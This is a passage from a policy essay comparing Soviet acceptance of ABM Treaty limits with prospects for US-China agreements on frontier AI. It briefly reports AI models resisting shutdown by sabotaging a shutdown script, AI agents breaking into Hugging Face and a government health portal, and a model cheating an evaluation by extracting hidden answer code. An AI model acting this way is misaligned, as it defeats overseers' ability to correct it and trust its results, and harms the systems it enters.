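On June 10, 1971, three weeks after Nixon announced that the two governments would negotiate an ABM agreement, the Soviet Council of Ministers authorized the A-135. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* says the plans called for three long-range interceptor complexes 600 to 800 kilometers from Moscow, about as far away as Leningrad or Kiev. Three complexes of a shorter-range system, the S-225, would back them up. This layout would probably have protected much of the western Soviet Union as well as the capital.

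It was also far outside the 150-kilometer radius the treaty later set. After the signing, designers redrew the A-135 to fit within 100 kilometers in the Moscow region. They dropped the S-225 complexes but kept their fast short-range missile. The 1974 protocol led to another redesign, which took until 1976. The finished system had 84 launchers according to the website, under the limit of 100, and went on full combat duty only in December 1995. The website is the work of a private enthusiast, so some details may be wrong, but if they are right, Soviet engineers gave up something they were planning to build because of the treaty.

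This fits poorly with the idea that Moscow gave up nothing by signing the treaty. It also fits poorly with the idea that Moscow was persuaded, because the government approved an ambitious new defense a year after its negotiators had accepted a defense of the capital only. The military and the designers may have been preparing for the talks to fail, or may have paid them little attention.

Even so, Soviet officials do not seem to have expected much from the A-135. The research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces has translated part of a 1985 memorandum from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, an adviser to the party secretary in charge of the defense industry. According to the memorandum, the A-135 was meant to stop one or two modern ICBMs, or up to 35 of the shorter-range Pershing II missiles that the United States had placed in West Germany. The improved A-35 then on duty could stop a single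 missile, and only from some directions. These figures fit McNamara's remark about an "almost theological desire" to protect Moscow better than they fit the view that the Soviet Union planned to ride out a nuclear war behind its defenses.

The memorandum also says that all Soviet development complied with the ABM Treaty except for two projects, whose deployment would have broken it. The S-550 was a short-range interceptor for especially valuable sites, and Sambo apparently would have fired metal rods at warheads just above missile silos. Under the 1974 protocol the Soviet Union had chosen to defend Moscow, so it could not also defend silos elsewhere. Neither project entered service. Work on the S-550 seems to have stopped after 1991. Sambo disappeared from the documents in 1986, and another silo defense, Mozyr, replaced it.

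In 1978 the Soviet Union approved an even larger program. It called for a new system to protect the Moscow industrial region, the A-235, and later the A-1035, which would have extended protection to other administrative and military centers. The program was approved five years before Reagan proposed his own missile defense, so it was not a response to him.

Soviet officials knew what the treaty prohibited and kept a list of the exceptions, but they went on paying for projects that they could deploy only if the treaty ended. Research on fixed, land-based systems was legal, and the Americans did it too. Still, this pattern is easier to explain if the Soviets accepted the limits as a bargain than if they had changed their beliefs about missile defense.

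The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clearer breach, because it was an early warning radar deep inside Siberia rather than on the edge of the country. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation in 1983. The Soviets made counter-accusations for several years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and promised to dismantle the radar.

Large radars take longer to build than interceptors, so Americans who agreed with Pipes had reason to see Krasnoyarsk as preparation for a nationwide defense. But one radar provides little defense without interceptors. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes most of the other compliance problems as being in "gray" areas. The Krasnoyarsk breach shows that Soviet officials were prepared to ignore an inconvenient rule. It is weaker evidence of what they thought about missile defense, because early warning radars are also useful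 to a country without one.

### Moscow defends the treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Soviet leadership immediately accused him of trying to take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Nazarkin recalls Soviet negotiators arguing that an American shield would encourage the United States to strike first. American scientists had made the same argument about crises at Pugwash in the 1960s.

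The two governments had now swapped positions on the treaty too. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" interpretation that would have let it develop and test space-based weapons such as lasers. Moscow insisted on the treaty "as signed in 1972," a slogan that Podvig points out left out the 1974 protocol. Podvig gives the US Senate most of the credit for stopping the broad interpretation, because it did not want presidents reinterpreting treaties without its consent. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviets offered large concessions on offensive weapons but withdrew them when Reagan would not limit SDI.

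All this fits persuasion, but Moscow would probably have done the same without being persuaded, because the Soviet Union was behind in the relevant technology and the treaty was its best legal argument against the American program. The test of whether Soviet leaders believed the case for limiting missile defense is whether they applied it to their own weapons.

The Soviet response to SDI gives little support to the view that Soviet beliefs changed. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs that response from Kataev's papers. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs, one on ground-based defenses and one on space weapons, to develop the technology by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defense. Soviet leaders worried that new missile defenses would be destabilizing, but Podvig finds that these worries played "essentially no role" in the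 programs, mostly because the defense industry did not normally consider such things. Scientists under Velikhov had concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

However, the 1985 decision did not commit the government to deploying anything. The Soviet Union soon put more effort into advanced missiles and antisatellite weapons that could defeat an American defense, which was cheaper than building a similar defense of its own. The Soviets thus responded much as McNamara had predicted, whether or not they accepted his argument.

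Soviet opposition to missile defense also softened when relations improved. The Center for Naval Analyses (1989) noted that prominent Soviets were suggesting Moscow might prefer defenses on both sides to the treaty, if the United States kept its ambitions modest. A paper published by the Wilson Center (1991) reported growing evidence that some political and military figures favored letting both countries put defenses in space, in return for ending or strictly limiting the modernization of offensive forces. On October 5, 1991, Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss an American proposal for limited non-nuclear defenses. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin offered to build and operate a global defense jointly with the United States.

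By 1995 this enthusiasm had faded, and Yeltsin told his parliament that further cuts in offensive weapons were possible only if the ABM Treaty survived as signed in 1972. A firm believer in mutual vulnerability would probably have been less drawn to the proposals Gorbachev and Yeltsin made. But the argument against missile defense applies to rivals, so a leader who thought the rivalry was over could drop it without contradicting himself.

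### Washington leaves the treaty

The United States had spent years urging Moscow to give up missile defenses, but by the end of the 1980s its negotiators were trying to interest the Soviets in building their own. Nazarkin complains about this, because he thought it would mean a ruinous race with no benefit to Soviet security. In December 1989 he accompanied eight Soviet scientists to two American SDI laboratories. He could see their professional interest, and says he repeated that the treaty was "our icon" at every stop, like a sort of political commissar.

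The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Moscow had declared in 1991 that it might respond to such a withdrawal by leaving START, the treaty on cutting strategic offensive weapons, but it did not leave.

McNamara was still making his old case in 1986, so he had not changed his mind. But different people were in power, and they faced different threats and had more faith in American technology. If breaking with the treaty's logic proves that a country never believed it, as the test of conduct assumes, then the Americans never believed it either. Perhaps a government holds such a belief only while the officials who hold it are in charge.

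Russia still uses the argument. Stefanovich writes in *The Indispensable Link* that Russian officials do not expect American defenses to stop a full attack. They fear that the United States could destroy many Russian missiles first and then intercept the rest. Russia has continued to develop its own defenses, along with missiles designed to get past American ones. It officially holds that future talks must cover defensive and offensive weapons together, as Moscow first proposed in 1966. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, mentioned this link in its preamble but did not limit defenses. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits either kind of weapon.

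### The missing records

Three sets of Soviet records would probably do the most to settle the dispute. The Politburo's papers could show why it sent Dobrynin to sound out the Americans in 1966 and what it told the SALT delegation about capital-only defense in 1970. The Defense Council's records might show whether political and military leaders discussed Safeguard or the danger of provoking more American missiles. The Military-Industrial Commission oversaw the weapons programs, and its files should explain the cuts to the defenses around Moscow in 1964 and 1967–68. If the commission stopped work because the A-35 had failed against decoys, and the Politburo then looked for something to get in return, persuasion would explain little of the Soviet decision to accept limits.

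Historians have not had access to most of this evidence. Some individual documents have been released, such as Andropov's memorandum of April 1971, but the Politburo's papers for these years seem to be only partly open, and those of the other two bodies appear to be largely closed. Kataev's collection is available and contains copies of official documents, but he took up his post in 1974, two years after the treaty was signed. Millionshchikov's papers in the Academy's archive cover the scientists' side.

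Even full access to Soviet records might not settle the question. The BDM researchers defended their interviews partly by arguing that written records rarely show why a government made a decision. Soviet minutes might record only that the Politburo approved a draft by Gromyko and Grechko. The drafts and the objections to them would be more useful, beginning with the note that Timerbaev carried to Gromyko in the winter of 1965–66 and the replies from Shchukin's council.

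## Whether rival AI governments could be persuaded: the opposing views

At Glassboro the American government knew which limit it wanted and had to persuade only one other government. Nobody is in that position with frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them). The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its systems may become, and neither seems to be asking the other for one.

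### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death").

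Talks resumed in September 2026. On September 24 China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. On September 25, after President Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another exchange by November.

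The American and Chinese governments did not agree on what to call the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Trump's administration uses "super intelligence," or SI, for AI in general. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called it a "China-US AI Dialogue," although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments also count the meetings differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration described the November talks as the first, though Beijing had already counted a first dialogue in September. These differences are small, but they suggest that the two sides had agreed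 on little beyond meeting.

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement. Earlier in 2026, AI agents built on the American company OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian government health portal. If such agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 more than the ABM Treaty, because it could help leaders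 manage an accident but would not stop either country from building anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement was missing from the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control." Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Washington had not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge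 of military AI* (2026) reports that by November 28 neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for November 27. By early December, neither seems to have confirmed that it took place or announced its outcome. Bessent had said on November 10 he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

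Trump has refused to slow American development, saying that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

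### The case for learning restraint

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty for Nixon, came to see the nuclear agreements as a guide for AI. In the last months of his life, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that even deadly rivals found dangers that threatened them both. Neither superpower wanted terrorists to steal a weapon, more countries to acquire the bomb, or a crisis in which each side felt it had to strike first. Once neither could attack without being destroyed in return, each learned to limit itself and looked for ways to persuade the other to do the same.

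Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China had a brief opportunity to do something similar, because only those two countries had the talent and computing power to train the most sophisticated models. They proposed modest first steps. Biden and Xi would privately discuss how each assessed the risks and what each was doing about them, then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists like the Doty group. Formal negotiations and an international agency would come later.

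They rejected more ambitious ideas, such as a pause in AI development or control by a global body. They wrote that no great power had ever given up developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty is consistent with this only because both countries gave up deployment but continued their research. Research and deployment are harder to separate for AI, since a company that has trained a model has already done most of the work needed to use it.

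Kissinger and Allison also write that the two superpowers limited missile defenses to avoid instability in a crisis. This fairly describes what Smith wanted and what Semenov said, but it fits Kissinger's own conduct as a negotiator less well. That may make the precedent more encouraging. If officials who wanted the treaty for different reasons could still agree on strict limits, American and Chinese leaders might not need to share a theory of AI risk to reach an agreement.

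Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, argued in June 2026 that AI rivals need a doctrine comparable to the one nuclear rivals learned. This is a more demanding condition than accepting limits. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defense, but it probably never accepted the American doctrine behind them.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the nuclear precedent. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They follow the strategist Colin Gray in arguing that races in technology are about politics. In their view, the United States and China want different world orders, so China will take part in an agreement only to the extent that it expects to gain an advantage.

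Skeptics' best argument is that uneven enforcement could make a treaty with equal terms restrain mainly one side. If the United States and China both signed, American law would hold American companies to the treaty, but the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies had to comply. Skeptics also argue that AI cannot be counted like missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

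Dodge and Hochberg think the United States has a better option anyway: deny China the most advanced chips and the tools for making them as broadly as possible, and build American AI as quickly as possible. The United States and its allies control this technology, an advantage that could last five to ten years. If the approach works, Washington has little reason to give up its lead in return for a promise.

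The history of the ABM Treaty partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. Moscow violated the treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, while the US Senate would not let Reagan reinterpret the treaty. But Soviet designers seem to have shrunk the A-135 missile defense system to comply, so Dodge and Hochberg's description of Soviet compliance as extremely poor is too sweeping in this case.

Some of their evidence also counts against their own policy of relying on export controls. They cite Singapore's charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They take such leaks in the export controls as a sign that nobody could enforce an AI agreement.

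They also describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing both examples. If such behavior became dangerous in stronger systems, it could appear first in American ones. Denying chips to China would not reduce that risk, and building faster could increase it.

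### Does the weaker side want limits?

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants AI arms control because China is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, has reported by contrast that China distrusts agreements with a technologically superior rival. Soviet policy offers a precedent for each view. In 1967 a freeze on missiles would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and Kosygin would not even set a date for talks, which fits Zhao's account. But three years later Moscow readily accepted low limits on missile defense, where the Americans had the better technology, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect.

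Much depends on the kind of limit. Suppose AI capability could be measured on a single scale, with the leader at 100 and its rival at 70. The leader gains 20 points a year and the rival 15. This is how things would stand after four years:

| | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 180 | 130 | 50 |
| Both freeze now | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Neither may exceed 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The cap at 120 is very attractive to the rival, and it is the kind of agreement that Dodge and Hochberg fear. The leader reaches the cap after one year and the rival after three years and four months, by which time the leader's advantage is gone.

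A freeze is harder for the rival to judge. It stops the gap from growing but makes it permanent, so a rival should accept it if it expects to fall further behind and refuse if it expects to overtake. McGuire says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which would make a freeze unattractive. But Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders came to agree with him, they might want a freeze more, but Washington would then have less reason to offer one.

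The weaker side may also worry that the stronger side could cheat without being caught, and so be wary even of a limit whose terms looked favorable.

In the Soviet case, parity made talks easier. By contrast, Chan thinks Trump has more leeway to approve discussions with China now because he is confident in the American lead. But a leader gives up much less by holding discussions than by accepting limits, and Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

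### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have mostly spoken about cooperation in general terms. On September 28, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone. He also said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said in November that cooperation should be the main theme of US-China relations and that the two countries should manage their differences. He noted that Trump and Xi had agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability," according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The phrase resembles the Pugwash scientists' language about strategic stability, but Xie was describing the whole relationship, including trade, so it does not show that Beijing has adopted their argument.

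Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing, and that China should not hold AI back merely because of one fear or another. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their designed parameters or change their own goals. The Russian news site Sia.ru reported this third-hand, citing the news agency TASS and the South China Morning Post.

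Gao's view counts somewhat against Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China has a strong preference for AI arms control. It is fairly close to Trump's, since both men accept some precautions but oppose slowing development. But Gao's exception could become important if future frontier systems were able to change their own goals, because a rule against such systems would then restrict the work that the two countries are competing over.

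Chinese scholars seem more willing to support rules for military AI. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, welcomed a joint statement by China and the Netherlands supporting international governance of military AI. He said that managing the technology's risks was urgent because armed forces already used it in operations, the Egyptian news site Elbalad reported, citing the South China Morning Post.

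The Chinese news outlet Caixin has also published a proposal that goes somewhat further than the official talks. In *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next*, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had spoken of a milder version, exchanging best practices for testing. Pre-release requirements could delay a dangerous release without capping anyone's capabilities, so they may be easier for both governments to accept.

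Public statements do not reliably show what Chinese leaders think. Kosygin defended ABM systems in public and in private while his government was still undecided about limiting them. Gao may likewise be giving one side of an argument inside China, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

### Deterrence instead of persuasion

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way around the problem. They argue that if one country appeared close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would fear for their survival and try to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking the training run or, if that failed, by attacking the data centers. A government that expected this would not try to build such an AI. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction," after mutual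 assured destruction.

On this view, a government can hold back without being persuaded by another. Chinese leaders would not need to believe that advanced AI is dangerous in itself, or to trust an American promise, as long as they expected the United States to stop them. The same would be true of American leaders if they expected China to stop them.

The threat still works only if each government believes that the other could detect a dangerous project, could disable it and would risk a war to do so. General Wheeler's remark in 1966 that deterrence is a state of mind applies here too. The two governments would also need a similar idea of which projects justify sabotage, or one of them might attack an ordinary commercial training run. They would probably have to talk about this, so some persuasion would be necessary after all.

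Accidents would also become more dangerous, because a country that expected sabotage would be quick to interpret an incident like the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as sabotage. The incident channel should therefore appeal both to people who rely on deterrence and to those who hope for an agreement.

Deterrence does less to stop a company from losing control of its own system. In an essay of November 22, 2026, quoted by VOA, Wang himself, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He urged researchers to leave the "default path." A foreign government's threat of sabotage might stop a project that everyone can see is dangerous, but it would not help much if the developers and their rivals both thought the project was safe.

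### Kosygin's reply as a lesson

The Glassboro summit has already come up in the debate about AI. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a newsletter article written the week after the Geneva talks, quotes Kosygin's angry reply that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" (McNamara remembered "offense" rather than "aggression.") The article takes its account of these years from *The Twilight Struggle*, the historian Hal Brands's book on the Cold War.

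Brands concludes that American policy in the 1960s involved "an intellectual breakthrough of sorts," the realization that safety might require putting stability ahead of advantage. But he adds that Khrushchev's successors "resisted the idea that security lay in vulnerability." ChinaTalk concludes that McNamara's logic could work only if the enemy also thought competition was futile. Negotiation became more serious only once the Soviet Union was near parity, and even then both sides kept looking for an advantage.

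The article calls it absurd to expect either country to restrain its AI development voluntarily before the technology reaches an obvious plateau. It considers talks about transparency "at least not unhelpful" and warns against humiliating a rival. Citing the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, it argues that Khrushchev might have stayed with détente in 1960 if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American spying capabilities. Bessent's televised remark that "obviously the U.S. is ahead" is perhaps the sort of thing the ChinaTalk article warns against.

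The lesson is reasonable but incomplete, because Kosygin's government signed the ABM Treaty less than five years after his reply. The treaty also does not fit the idea of a plateau very well. Soviet missile defense had arguably reached a plateau by 1970, but Laird and Packard expected American technology to keep improving, and Washington signed anyway.

Some on the American side now also make much the same argument about AI that Kosygin made about missiles. Bessent said in November that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one."

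McNamara's answer, that the other side would respond by building more, may be even stronger for AI. A Galosh interceptor could not destroy an American city, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for an attacker. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that one of its models had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A Chinese planner would have little reason to see such a model as purely defensive.

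### Who would have to be persuaded

Both governments would have to be persuaded on frontier AI, and in Washington that would have to start with the president. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after returning from Shenzhen.

Some Americans with influence over AI already favor restraint. The heads of American AI companies have called for slower development of frontier models, according to Sia.ru, but Trump rejected the idea because he did not want to lose the lead to China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Congress did much to stop Safeguard while the White House still wanted it, so its members are worth persuading too. But members who voted against Safeguard could argue that it would not work, which is harder to argue about AI.

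China's small leadership could probably adopt a new policy quickly if convinced, as Evangelista argued about the Soviet Union, but it is less clear who would convince it. Trade officials lead the official dialogue, and they may find it as hard to dispute their own military's technical claims as Dobrynin did. Scientists such as Gao could dispute such claims, but Gao does not seem to want general limits on frontier AI.

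Trump's two objections to limits would also need different answers. If he refuses mainly because China might get ahead, he would need to be confident that China was accepting the same limits and keeping to them, whether or not he thought AI was dangerous. If he refuses because limits would destroy trillions of dollars of value, someone would have to persuade him that reducing the danger was worth that loss, even if an agreement with Beijing were perfectly enforced.

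## Whether five years is a fair guide for AI

The Soviet government signed the ABM Treaty less than five years after Kosygin refused to set a date for talks. That might encourage anyone who hopes to persuade rival governments about AI. But AI is changing faster than missiles did, outsiders can see less of it, and the United States is still ahead of China. It is also unclear who could carry an argument from one side to the other.

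### From first approach to treaty

The treaty came 59 months after McNamara made his case to Kosygin over lunch. By then, Americans had been making that case for more than eight years, since McNamara and Foster first approached Dobrynin in January 1964. The table divides this period into stages. The last column shows roughly how many times a quantity would double in each stage if it doubled every four months, which is about how fast one common measure of AI ability has grown.

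| Stage | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| First American approach to Glassboro, January 1964 to June 1967 | 41 | 10 |
| Glassboro to the agreement to hold talks, July 1968 | 12 | 3 |
| Agreement to the opening of SALT, November 1969 | 17 | 4 |
| Opening of SALT to the treaty, May 1972 | 30 | 7.5 |

The United States and China are arguably closer to the superpowers' position in 1964 than in 1967, because neither seems to have proposed a limit on frontier AI to the other. That would make eight years a fairer guide than five.

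There are also reasons to expect a shorter wait. Part of the time before Glassboro went into making a strange idea familiar, but Chinese officials already know what arms control is. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and Nixon's slow start then delayed talks by more than a year. The Soviet position on defense also changed well before the treaty was signed. Moscow showed interest in capital-only defense 34 months after Glassboro, and the two sides spent most of the next two years bargaining over offensive weapons and the number of sites.

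### Fifteen doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The hours measure the task's difficulty, so the agent may finish much sooner.

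In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that horizons were doubling about every four months, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in June. On November 20, METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

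If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double about 15 times in 59 months and grow roughly 28,000-fold. An AI that began with a horizon of 40 hours would end with one of about 550 years of full-time human work. The final horizon would be about 1,700 years if the doubling time were 3.6 months, and about seven years if it were seven months, which is close to the average pace from 2019 through 2025.

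The calculation only shows how much AI could change if diplomats took as long as they did over missile defense. It is not a forecast, because a small change in the doubling time changes the answer enormously, and nobody could test an AI on a 550-year task, since nobody has ever worked on one task for that long.

In May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long these would take a person. Cotra gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on how METR analyzes its data. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. In June METR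 (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The November update added longer tasks, which should help, but according to its full title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

The doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more regularly above 30 minutes, so the result casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

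AI agents also do worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, agents doing research inside OpenAI complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 percent horizon on this work is therefore probably a few hours rather than a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies a stricter standard of 80 percent success and gets horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

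But these figures are changing quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two- to four-hour tasks, half the latest figure.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic Has Not Put the Brakes on AI") gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It was very unsure of this number but confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

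Some people expect much faster change. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will happen in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even most people who worry about extreme AI risks think they are more likely a few years away. If Kokotajlo is right, even the 12 months Moscow took to agree to talks after Glassboro would be too long.

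### What delay cost in the 1970s

Delay does harm when the technology advances before limits are agreed, as happened with MIRVs. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968, the month Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia and plans for talks collapsed. It put its first Minuteman III missiles into silos in 1970, while the SALT delegations were meeting in Vienna. The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union flight-tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and later put ten warheads on the SS-18.

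McNamara had ordered Minuteman III partly to get past a large Soviet missile defense. The ABM Treaty banned such a defense, but by then the missiles existed and the United States kept deploying them.

A ban on missiles with multiple warheads would have been easiest to check before the tests were complete. Other countries can observe a missile test, but satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

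A MIRV ban faced other obstacles besides delay. Some American agencies were interested in a ban in May 1969, according to Burr, but Kissinger thought it would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. Later the two governments each proposed limits that suited their own programs. Earlier talks might therefore have failed too, but they would have started before the Americans knew that MIRVs worked.

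Diplomats in 1972 counted launchers, and the competition moved to warheads. Something similar could happen with AI. An AI agreement would probably count the computing power that developers use to train a model. But reasoning models can gain new abilities without more training, by computing for longer when they answer a question. If negotiators spent five years on training limits, developers might rely much more on this method by the time the talks ended.

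Fujimoto and Benz (2026) share this worry in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may advance considerably before negotiators finish.

### What outsiders can see

The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, but the ABM Treaty worked without it because satellites could detect launch sites and large radars. Satellites can also detect large AI data centers, which contain thousands of chips and use a lot of power.

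*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what an agreement on this would require. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing power and let a joint body monitor it. Data centers would keep records that operators could not secretly alter. Chips might also use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the details.

Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing, though. The same data center may be used to train a new model, run a commercial product and do work for an intelligence agency. To distinguish these uses, inspectors would need information about the network and the workload, which could also reveal how a country organizes its most valuable research. Daley points out that AI could make this problem worse by helping a government draw more conclusions from the same records. The side under inspection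 would then want to share less, even as the other side demanded more.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" for much the same reason. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose that leading governments and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other profitable markets. The cartel would help inspectors tell military systems from civilian ones, but it would not limit frontier AI in general.

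Inspectors would also need some way to measure danger. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the legal but outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts generally accept.

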